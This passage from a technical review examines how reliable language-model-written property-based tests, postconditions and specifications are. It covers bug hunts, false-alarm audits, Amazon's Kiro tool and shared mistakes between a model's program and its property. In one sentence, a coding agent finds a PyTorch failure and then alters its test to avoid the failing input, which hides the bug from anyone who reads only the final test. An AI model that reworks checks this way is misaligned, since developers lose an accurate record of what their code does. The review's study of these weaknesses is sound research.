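Naziri and colleagues tested the same agent, with newer models, on programs that are harder to test than Python packages. They chose two programs from each of five domains: deep learning libraries, databases, system software, compilers, and engines that run language models. Tests for most of these need input written in a language the program accepts, such as a database query or a C program. They supplied a small amount of code to start each program and return its output, and the model wrote everything else.

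The agent and the older tool from Vikram and colleagues each tested 30 features of each program. The older tool writes tests from documentation and never runs them. With Claude Opus 5, the agent wrote 2,352 usable tests and the older tool wrote 6,853, both at about $2.20 per feature. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a much cheaper open model, the agent's total cost fell from $671 to $13. Its tests reached less of the code than with Opus, but still more than the older tool's tests did on all ten programs.

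The researchers ran all the tests for 30 minutes per program. For each tool, they examined 30 distinct failures chosen at random from those it produced with Opus 5. A failure counted as real if it broke a documented rule, exposed a security fault, or contradicted another implementation that should have behaved identically. Of the 30 failures examined for each tool, 9 of the agent's were real and 4 of the older tool's were. The samples are too small to show that the agent was better.

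Most of the tests nevertheless raised no false alarm. The agent's 2,352 tests produced 627 distinct failures. If 70% of these were false, the tests raised about 440 false alarms, so at most 19% of the tests raised one, and fewer if some tests failed in several ways. The same calculation gives about 16% for the older tool. These programs are mature and most of their features work, so even a fairly low rate of faulty tests produces more false alarms than real ones, as in the earlier calculation for programs that are rarely wrong. The remaining tests weren't all good, since a property that is too weak also raises no alarm.

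#### Reports to maintainers

In a separate bug hunt, Naziri and colleagues ran the agent on 742 features and filed 180 reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and had not yet decided on the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and maintainers had fixed 23 of those.

The other 44 were duplicates of bugs that others had reported. To exclude bugs that could have been in the model's training data, the team counted a duplicate only if its first public report came after the model's training cutoff. If Opus 5 found a bug that was public before its cutoff, they repeated the test with Opus 4.8, which has an earlier cutoff. The duplicates are good evidence that the alarms were real, because other people had independently found the same bugs.

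The rejection rate of 3 in 180 isn't directly comparable with the 21 false alarms in 30, because the two figures describe different stages of the work. Before filing anything, the team had a language model discard failures it classified as false alarms. A person then read each remaining candidate and reproduced it on the newest version of the program. Nobody reviewed the discarded failures, so the bug hunt doesn't show how many of the agent's original alarms were false or how many real bugs the model discarded.

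The audits differ mainly in how much filtering came first:

| Alarms | Filtering before the audit | Who judged them | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tool, ten programs | none | researchers | 4 of 30 (13%) |
| Agent, ten programs | agent revises its own tests | researchers | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Agent, Python packages | agent screens failures, lowest-scoring fifth left out | researchers | 28 of 50 (56%) |
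| Agent, Python packages, full marks | agent screens failures, only top scores kept | researchers | 18 of 21 (86%) |
| Agent, bug hunt | language model discards failures, people check the rest | maintainers | 109 of 180 (61%), with 68 undecided |

The second and third rows involve different models and different kinds of program, so filtering can't be the only reason for the gap between them. The items counted also differ. In the second row, one wrong property could count several times if it failed with several error messages, whereas each item in the third row is a report the agent decided to write.

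#### Behaviour that a test can't see

Naziri and colleagues found that the agent had particular trouble with programs whose output shows little of what they do. One example is cronie, which runs jobs at set times. Its manual explains which lines of a configuration file are settings and which are jobs, but the program doesn't print how it interpreted each line, so a test has no output to compare with the manual.

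The agent found an indirect way to check whether the program interprets the line as a setting. The program accepts at most 1,000 settings, so the test writes 1,000 of them and then adds the line. If the program reports an error, it has interpreted the line as another setting. The test works only because the agent knew about the limit, which has nothing to do with the property. Few undocumented decisions inside a program will have a side effect that makes them this easy to test.

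Some of the agent's tests also miss bugs by design. A test for PostgreSQL discards every query that the server rejects, because the generator might have produced an invalid query. The test therefore can't detect a server that rejects valid queries. In another case, the agent found and reported a failure in a PyTorch function, then changed the test to avoid the input that caused it. Someone reading only the final test wouldn't know that the agent had found a failure.

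#### Comparison with fuzzers

Running another tool can reveal some of the bugs that an agent missed. Naziri and colleagues ran the agent's tests for 12 hours alongside fuzzers built for particular kinds of program. On the GCC and Clang compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found 4, with none in common, so the agent missed at least 23. These counts don't measure the agent's recall, because it tested only 30 features of each compiler while MetaMut exercised the whole program.

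The agent reached 73% to 79% as much of the compilers' code as MetaMut did, and 85% as much of PostgreSQL's code as SQLancer, the leading database fuzzer. On 50 PyTorch functions, it reached more code than either of the two fuzzers built for such libraries.

Fuzzers mostly look for crashes, but only 24 of the 180 bugs in the agent's reports were crashes, hangs or unexpected errors. The other 156 were wrong results, which a tool can recognise only if it has a property to compare them with. For example, the ArangoDB database has a function that replaces one piece of text with another. The agent's test required this function to return the same result as Python's replacement function. When given an empty text, the ArangoDB function returned no value instead of an empty text. The developers confirmed the bug and merged a fix the next day.

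A language model classified 500 of the agent's tests and labeled 78% as testing a property stated in documentation. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two methods by having a fuzzer supply the inputs and a language model supply the properties. This seems sensible, since input generators were also the more common cause of missed bugs in PBT-Bench.

### Generated programs that pass their tests

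Alarms on generated programs raise the same question, but the code is new and more likely to be wrong. *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* introduces X-PBT, a method in which a model writes property-based tests for programs that have already passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 wrote the programs for tasks from HumanEval and MBPP+, another collection of short Python problems. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of the programs failed a property. The 3.6% to 7.4% mentioned earlier is the failure rate for MBPP+ programs that had also passed the hidden tests.

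A failure can come from a wrong property, so these rates are not error rates for the programs. If the generated tests rejected just 3% of correct programs, that would account for most of the failures at the lower end of the range.

A manual audit found that 26% of the failures were cases where a correct property exposed a bug in the benchmark's own reference solution. Such bugs can also let a wrong program pass hidden tests, because benchmarks often compute the expected outputs by running the reference solution. A program with the same bug then passes, while a correct program may fail.

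The 26% is a minimum for the share of real alarms. The other 74% can include false alarms as well as programs that were wrong although the reference was right, which are the cases a user would care about most.

A model that tests its own programs might be too lenient, for instance by writing properties that fit its own solution. To check for this bias, the team ran a round-robin with different models as the test writers and concluded that the bias does not explain the failure rates. A round-robin detects differences between models, so it would miss a misreading of the task that all of them share.

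The earlier *From Prompts to Properties* (2025) applied the same idea to StarCoder and CodeLlama, two older open models. Between 18% and 23% of their programs failed the properties outright, and another 30% to 32% satisfied only some of them. The extracted properties omitted 9% to 13% of the constraints in the tasks. Omitting a constraint makes a property too weak, so some wrong programs probably passed too.

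### A product that turns requirements into properties

Developers can already use tools of this kind. The Hypothesis project has released the agent from Maaz and colleagues as a command for Claude Code. Amazon's programming tool Kiro starts from written requirements, before any code exists.

A user describes the software, and Kiro writes requirements in a fixed style, such as "WHEN an order is canceled, THE Order System SHALL refund all payments". Kiro then selects the requirements it classifies as testable, restates them as properties, and writes Hypothesis tests with generators. Kiro's *Does your code match your spec?* uses the example of a traffic light simulator in which at most one direction may have a green light at a time. The generator produces random sequences of commands, and the test checks the lights after each command.

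This property is partial, since a simulator whose lights were always red would pass. The test also depends on its input generator, and none of the three sample inputs Amazon shows includes a command to turn a light green, although other random inputs may.

If a test fails, the fault may lie in the code, the property or the original requirement. Kiro can repair the code automatically, but when the code might be right, it prompts the developer to choose which of the three to change. Amazon thus leaves the hardest part of the audit to the developer, who knows what the software is for. The property tests are optional by default.

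Amazon's *Property-Based Testing Caught a Security Bug I Never Would Have Found* describes a case in which Kiro tested code for storing a chat application's secret keys. The property, that a saved key should come back unchanged, failed on the 75th random input and exposed a mistake that could have led to a security problem. This shows that the method can work on generated code, but a single success doesn't show how often it raises false alarms.

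Amazon's documentation for the feature, *Correctness with Property-based tests* (updated August 2026), does not report how many of the properties are correct or how many of the alarms are real. It does warn that a test will pass on faulty code if the property is too weak or states the wrong rule.

Kiro also has an optional step that looks for faults in the requirements themselves. According to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*, a language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver groups the translations that mean the same thing. If nearly all of them agree, Kiro accepts the majority version. If they fall into two or so main groups, it asks the user to choose. For example, "remove the record" could mean deleting a record permanently or only hiding it from users. If the translations are scattered, Kiro rejects them all and the requirement needs rewording.

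Comparing translations is a good way to find ambiguous requirements, but agreement between them doesn't prove that they are right, because a model can misread a sentence the same way every time. Amazon gives no figures from its evaluation of this step. It found that models were quite good at translating what a requirement states explicitly, but weaker at supplying assumptions that everyone in the field takes for granted, such as that nobody can cancel an order before submitting it.

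## Kinds of error, and whether the program shares them

Wrong properties range from conditions that require almost nothing to conditions based on a misreading of a single word in the task. Different errors need different checks. A model is also likely to repeat some of these errors in the programs it writes, and a property will not reveal an error that the program shares.

### Conditions that allow too much

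One VeriContest problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array. Xie and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a specification, a program and a proof for it all at once. The program was a correct binary search. The postcondition, translated into Python, was this:

```python
def post_search(result, nums, target):
    return len(result) == 2
```

For [5, 7, 7, 8, 8, 10] and the target 8, the right answer is [3, 4], but this condition only requires the program to return two numbers, so it also accepts [0, 0] or any other pair. The program passed every test, and Verus accepted the proof because the program always returns two numbers.

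The precondition was wrong too, because it did not require the array to be sorted. A binary search can give wrong answers on an unsorted array, so a full postcondition would have made the proof fail and exposed the omission. GPT-5.5 wrote a much better specification for the same problem, but Verus rejected its proof. A developer who kept whatever passed verification would have kept the worse specification.

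A subtler error appeared in a draft by the coding agent that helped to build VeriContest. In this problem, a large burger takes four slices of tomato and one of cheese, and a small burger takes two slices of tomato and one of cheese. The task is to use up all the slices. The answer is the number of burgers of each size, or an empty list if there is no solution. A solution exists exactly when the number of tomato slices is even and between two and four times the number of cheese slices. The draft used this fact in only one direction:

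```python
def post_burgers(result, tomato, cheese):
    possible = tomato % 2 == 0 and 2 * cheese <= tomato <= 4 * cheese
    return len(result) != 2 or possible
```

The last line means that *if* the result contains two numbers, a solution must exist. With 16 slices of tomato and 7 of cheese, the right answer is one large burger and six small ones, but the draft also accepts an empty list, as it would for any input. The expert reviewers initially disagreed about this specification, then made the condition work in both directions, which in Python would be `(len(result) == 2) == possible`. Other conditions, omitted here, check the two numbers.

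In larger projects, the missing condition is often quite basic. Most of the incomplete postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined constrained the return value too little, and in about a third of the 50 cases that value was something as simple as a number. Another 8 ignored part of an object's data. One of these checked several fields that a function sets up, but not `_points`, which the faulty version changed.

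### Missed details and rounding

The task that every model failed in the study by Prasetya and colleagues asks for the string in a list with the longest "stutter", a run of at least two of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 produced answers that passed 93% of the tests but wrongly counted repeated digits as stutters.

For the list ["hii", "a111"], the right answer is "hii". A postcondition that counts digits rejects this answer and accepts "a111", so it is both too strict and too weak. The example in the task description did not help because it compares "hiii!" with "woorld", neither of which contains digits. Prasetya and colleagues note that a human programmer might miss this detail too.

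GPT-4o passed all but one of the tests for another task, which involves multiplying, dividing and rounding down. Computers store most fractions inexactly, so the order of the steps can matter. In Python, `int(49 * 1 / 49)` is 1, but `int(49 * (1 / 49))` is 0. The test that GPT-4o failed depended on a similar inaccuracy. The task did not ask for exact arithmetic, so GPT-4o's answer is arguably correct if small inaccuracies are acceptable.

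### Missing and invented requirements

A model that can see a program sometimes specifies what the program does instead of what the program's description asks for. Faria and colleagues found four specifications that differed in meaning from the experts' versions, and this error explains all four.

One of them, for a function called `MaxDistEqual`, is the earlier example that lacked the precondition `len(a) > 0`. Without that precondition, the specification also covers empty arrays. This is harmless with the original program but could cause a false alarm if someone used the specification to test another program.

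The opposite error occurred with a search function that should return any position of x in an array, or -1 if x is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 added this condition to the postcondition:

```python
all(a[k] != x for k in range(result))
```

The condition requires the result to be the *first* position of x. For the array [3, 2, 1, 3] and x = 3, positions 0 and 3 are both correct, but the condition rejects 3. The program searched from the left, so it always returned the first position and never violated the condition.

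Models also write postconditions that require behaviour the code or its documentation does not support. These made up 17 (34%) of the 50 wrong postconditions that Zhang and Zhai examined.

### Properties that do not run

Most of the other failures in that sample came from misuse of the notation. In JML, the notation for Java, `\old(...)` gives the value an expression had before the function ran. One postcondition applied it to a variable that did not exist until the check was running, so there was no earlier value. More than half of the Java errors of this type involved `\old`.

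A property of this kind is unusable rather than too strict or too weak, and the first run usually reveals the problem. Such errors can go unnoticed for longer in Python checks, because Python reports many mistakes only when it reaches the faulty line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave ten answers to one of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks, of which nine were correct and one crashed during testing.

### Which checks find which errors

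A known right answer can only expose a postcondition that is too strict, and a deliberately wrong answer can only expose one that is too weak. As with input validators, only an invalid input can reveal that a precondition is too weak. The table applies this to the errors above:

| Kind of error | Fault | Known right answers | Altered outputs | Human reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition that requires almost nothing | too weak | miss it | find it | finds it easily |
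| One-way implication | too weak | miss it | find it if they include an empty answer | can miss it |
| Missed detail, such as "letter" | often both | find it if an input involves the detail | find it if an input involves the detail | can miss it |
| Missing precondition | too weak | miss it | miss it | finds it by comparison with the description |
| Invented requirement | too strict | find it if a right answer breaks the requirement | miss it | finds it by comparison with the description |
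| Rounding error | either | find it only with unusual numbers | find it only with unusual numbers | often misses it |
| Malformed code | unusable | find it | find it | rarely needed |

Known examples are the easiest check to obtain, since task descriptions often include a few. Automatically generated inputs can reveal details nobody thought of. They exposed GPT-4o's rounding error and the disagreement about whether a vertical tab counts as a space.

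### Why shared mistakes go unnoticed

All these checks use information from outside the model, such as known correct answers or a careful reader's judgment. A user who has a model write both the program and the property may have neither. The property can then reveal a mistake in the program only if it doesn't contain the same mistake.

Suppose a model takes "letter" to mean "character" in the stutter task and writes this program:

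```python
from itertools import groupby

def longest_run(s):
    return max((len(list(g)) for _, g in groupby(s)), default=0)

def longest_stutter(strings):
    best = max(strings, key=longest_run)
    return best if longest_run(best) >= 2 else None
```

It then writes a postcondition that works quite differently:

```python
def has_run(s, n):
    return any(s[i:i + n] == s[i] * n for i in range(len(s) - n + 1))

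def post_stutter(result, strings):
    if result is None:
        return not any(has_run(s, 2) for s in strings)
    return result in strings and any(
        has_run(result, n) and not any(has_run(s, n + 1) for s in strings)
        for n in range(2, len(result) + 1))
```

The program measures the longest run in each string. The postcondition looks for a run in the result that is at least as long as any run in the list. Both count digits, however, so the program returns "a111" for ["hii", "a111"] and the postcondition accepts it. Running more tests would not help, because the two agree on every non-empty list. There are four possible outcomes for this input:

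| Program | Postcondition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| counts only letters | counts only letters | no alarm, right answer |
| counts digits too | counts only letters | real alarm |
| counts only letters | counts digits too | false alarm |
| counts digits too | counts digits too | no alarm, wrong answer |

The number of missed bugs depends on how often the last row occurs. Suppose that a model misreads 5% of 10,000 tasks when it writes programs and 5% when it writes properties, and that whenever it misreads the same task twice, it does so in the same way:

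| Tasks misread both times | Real alarms | False alarms | Bugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, as expected by chance | 475 | 475 | 25 |
| 250, half of the mistakes | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 500, all of the mistakes | 0 | 0 | 500 |

The properties in the second row miss ten times as many bugs as those in the first but raise about half as many false alarms, so a developer who judged them by false alarms alone would think they had improved.

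### Programs that fail together

Researchers have studied shared mistakes mainly by comparing programs with other programs. The question first arose in N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

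*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the original specification. It combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed an initial screening. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

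Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric error. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle with a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5.

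Using a different agent only modestly reduced shared failures. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs written by the same agent failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written by different agents.

Majority voting still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made. The 419 failures in the worst groups probably came from the shared mistake about circles, which a majority vote cannot correct if two of the three programs make it.

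This experiment used a single task, but a broader study reached a similar conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models wrote for 224 contest-style problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

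Having a second model write the property should therefore help, but only partly, and it may help less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Agreement was higher between more accurate models and between models from the same developer. Multiple-choice questions are very different from programming tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the studies of programs.

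### Tests written after a faulty program

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared programs with tests directly, but used ordinary unit tests instead of properties. Five models wrote programs for tasks from three Python benchmarks. For each task, the researchers kept at most one faulty program per model, choosing the one that failed the fewest reference tests. They excluded programs that crashed or failed more than half the tests.

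The models then wrote tests either in the same conversation where they had just written the faulty program, or in a new one that contained only the task description. As in PBT-Bench, a test detected a fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, and tests written from the description alone detected about 25%.

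Once a model could see the code, it seemed to make little use of the description. Tests written from both detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone. Three more elaborate kinds of prompt, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that had the model check its own tests, did not remove the disadvantage.

The tests written from descriptions were not more numerous, and they did not consistently cover more of the code. They often triggered the fault less frequently, that is, fewer used an input for which the faulty program and the reference gave different outputs. The models that saw the code therefore often chose a suitable input but wrote the wrong expected output. Konstantinou and colleagues did not assess the expected outputs directly, but this pattern is consistent with the models copying the program's mistakes into the tests.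 In PBT-Bench, by contrast, the models' main weakness was choosing inputs.

Even the tests written from descriptions missed three-quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to detect. A model that misread a task the first time may also have misread it again in a new conversation. To separate the two explanations, one could have each model also write tests for other models' faulty programs and see whether it detects more of those faults than of its own.

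### Whether properties use different reasoning

Defenders of properties can reply that unit tests are a poor comparison, because a model may work out a test's expected output by following the same steps as the program. A property can describe the output without those steps, as in the earlier factorization example.

This reply is convincing for mistakes in method. The results of He and colleagues support it, since their model wrote an accurate check for at least 24 of the 37 problems it failed to solve, although some of those checks may have been partial. The difference in mistakes can also be unhelpful. GPT-5 solved some problems correctly but wrote wrong postconditions for them.

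The reply is much weaker when the model misreads the task. The two stutter functions use different methods but share the same wrong definition of a stutter. A property can use a different algorithm from the program and still depend on the model's interpretation of the task.

A property sometimes uses a method close to that of the program it checks. Faria and colleagues' programs include one that counts the distinct elements of a sorted array. The expert's postcondition puts the elements into a set and counts them. Claude Opus 4.5 instead counted the places where neighbouring elements differ, which was closer to how the program worked. The two methods agree on sorted arrays, but for [1, 2, 1] the set gives the right answer of 2 and the model's version gives 3. If somebody used the program on unsorted data, only the expert's postcondition would expose the wrong answer. However, only 3 of the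 110 specifications were closer to the program than the expert's version, even though the model could see every program.

For some tasks, a different method is hard to find. The missile program's conditions about circles have only yes-or-no answers, so a full property has to work out whether a suitable circle exists. A model that uses the wrong circle in the program could easily use it again in the property. If the program also had to return the circle's centre, the property would only need to measure the distance from the centre to each point.

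None of these studies measures how often a model's property accepts the mistakes in its own program. Chen, Dai and colleagues could probably estimate this from their existing CodeSpecBench data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 200 wrong programs for the benchmark's LeetCode problems, along with a specification for each problem. Checking those programs' outputs against the specifications would show how many mistakes the specifications miss. Repeating the check with other models' specifications would show how much of the problem comes from using the same model to write both the program and the specification.

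In the meantime, it is reasonable to have the model write the property from the description, in a new conversation that does not contain the program. The evidence comes mostly from unit tests, but Tambon and Papadakis found something similar when models judged outputs, and the errors in Faria and colleagues' specifications also followed the code. But the model then lacks any details that are only in the code, which mattered in Zhang and Zhai's real projects.

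### Ambiguous descriptions

An unclear description can cause the same error in the program and the property, even if different models write them. The missile specification is unclear about how to measure one of its angles. Two ways of measuring it are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different answers in borderline cases because the specification also prescribes an approximate method of comparing numbers. Some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for this reason.

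Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors in their experiment to weaknesses in the specification. Their analysis only partly supports this, since the most common error was using the wrong circle in a condition that seems clear enough. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest-style problems because they have precise descriptions and a single correct behaviour, and the programs still failed together. Ambiguity therefore causes some shared mistakes, but models also share mistakes on clearly specified tasks.

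Konstantinou and colleagues also tested deliberately vague descriptions. On one benchmark of short Python tasks, tests written from these descriptions still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more of the faults than tests written from the original description and the faulty code together. Vague descriptions did less harm than faulty code, perhaps because the tasks were simple and familiar enough for models to guess the intended behavior.

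A guess of this kind is less safe when several readings are plausible. Comparing several models' answers will not reveal the ambiguity if the models all choose the same reading, and Kiro's comparison of translations has the same limitation. In the stutter task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0, which came from different developers, both counted digits. A user who saw the input ["hii", "a111"] and the answer "a111" could have corrected them both.
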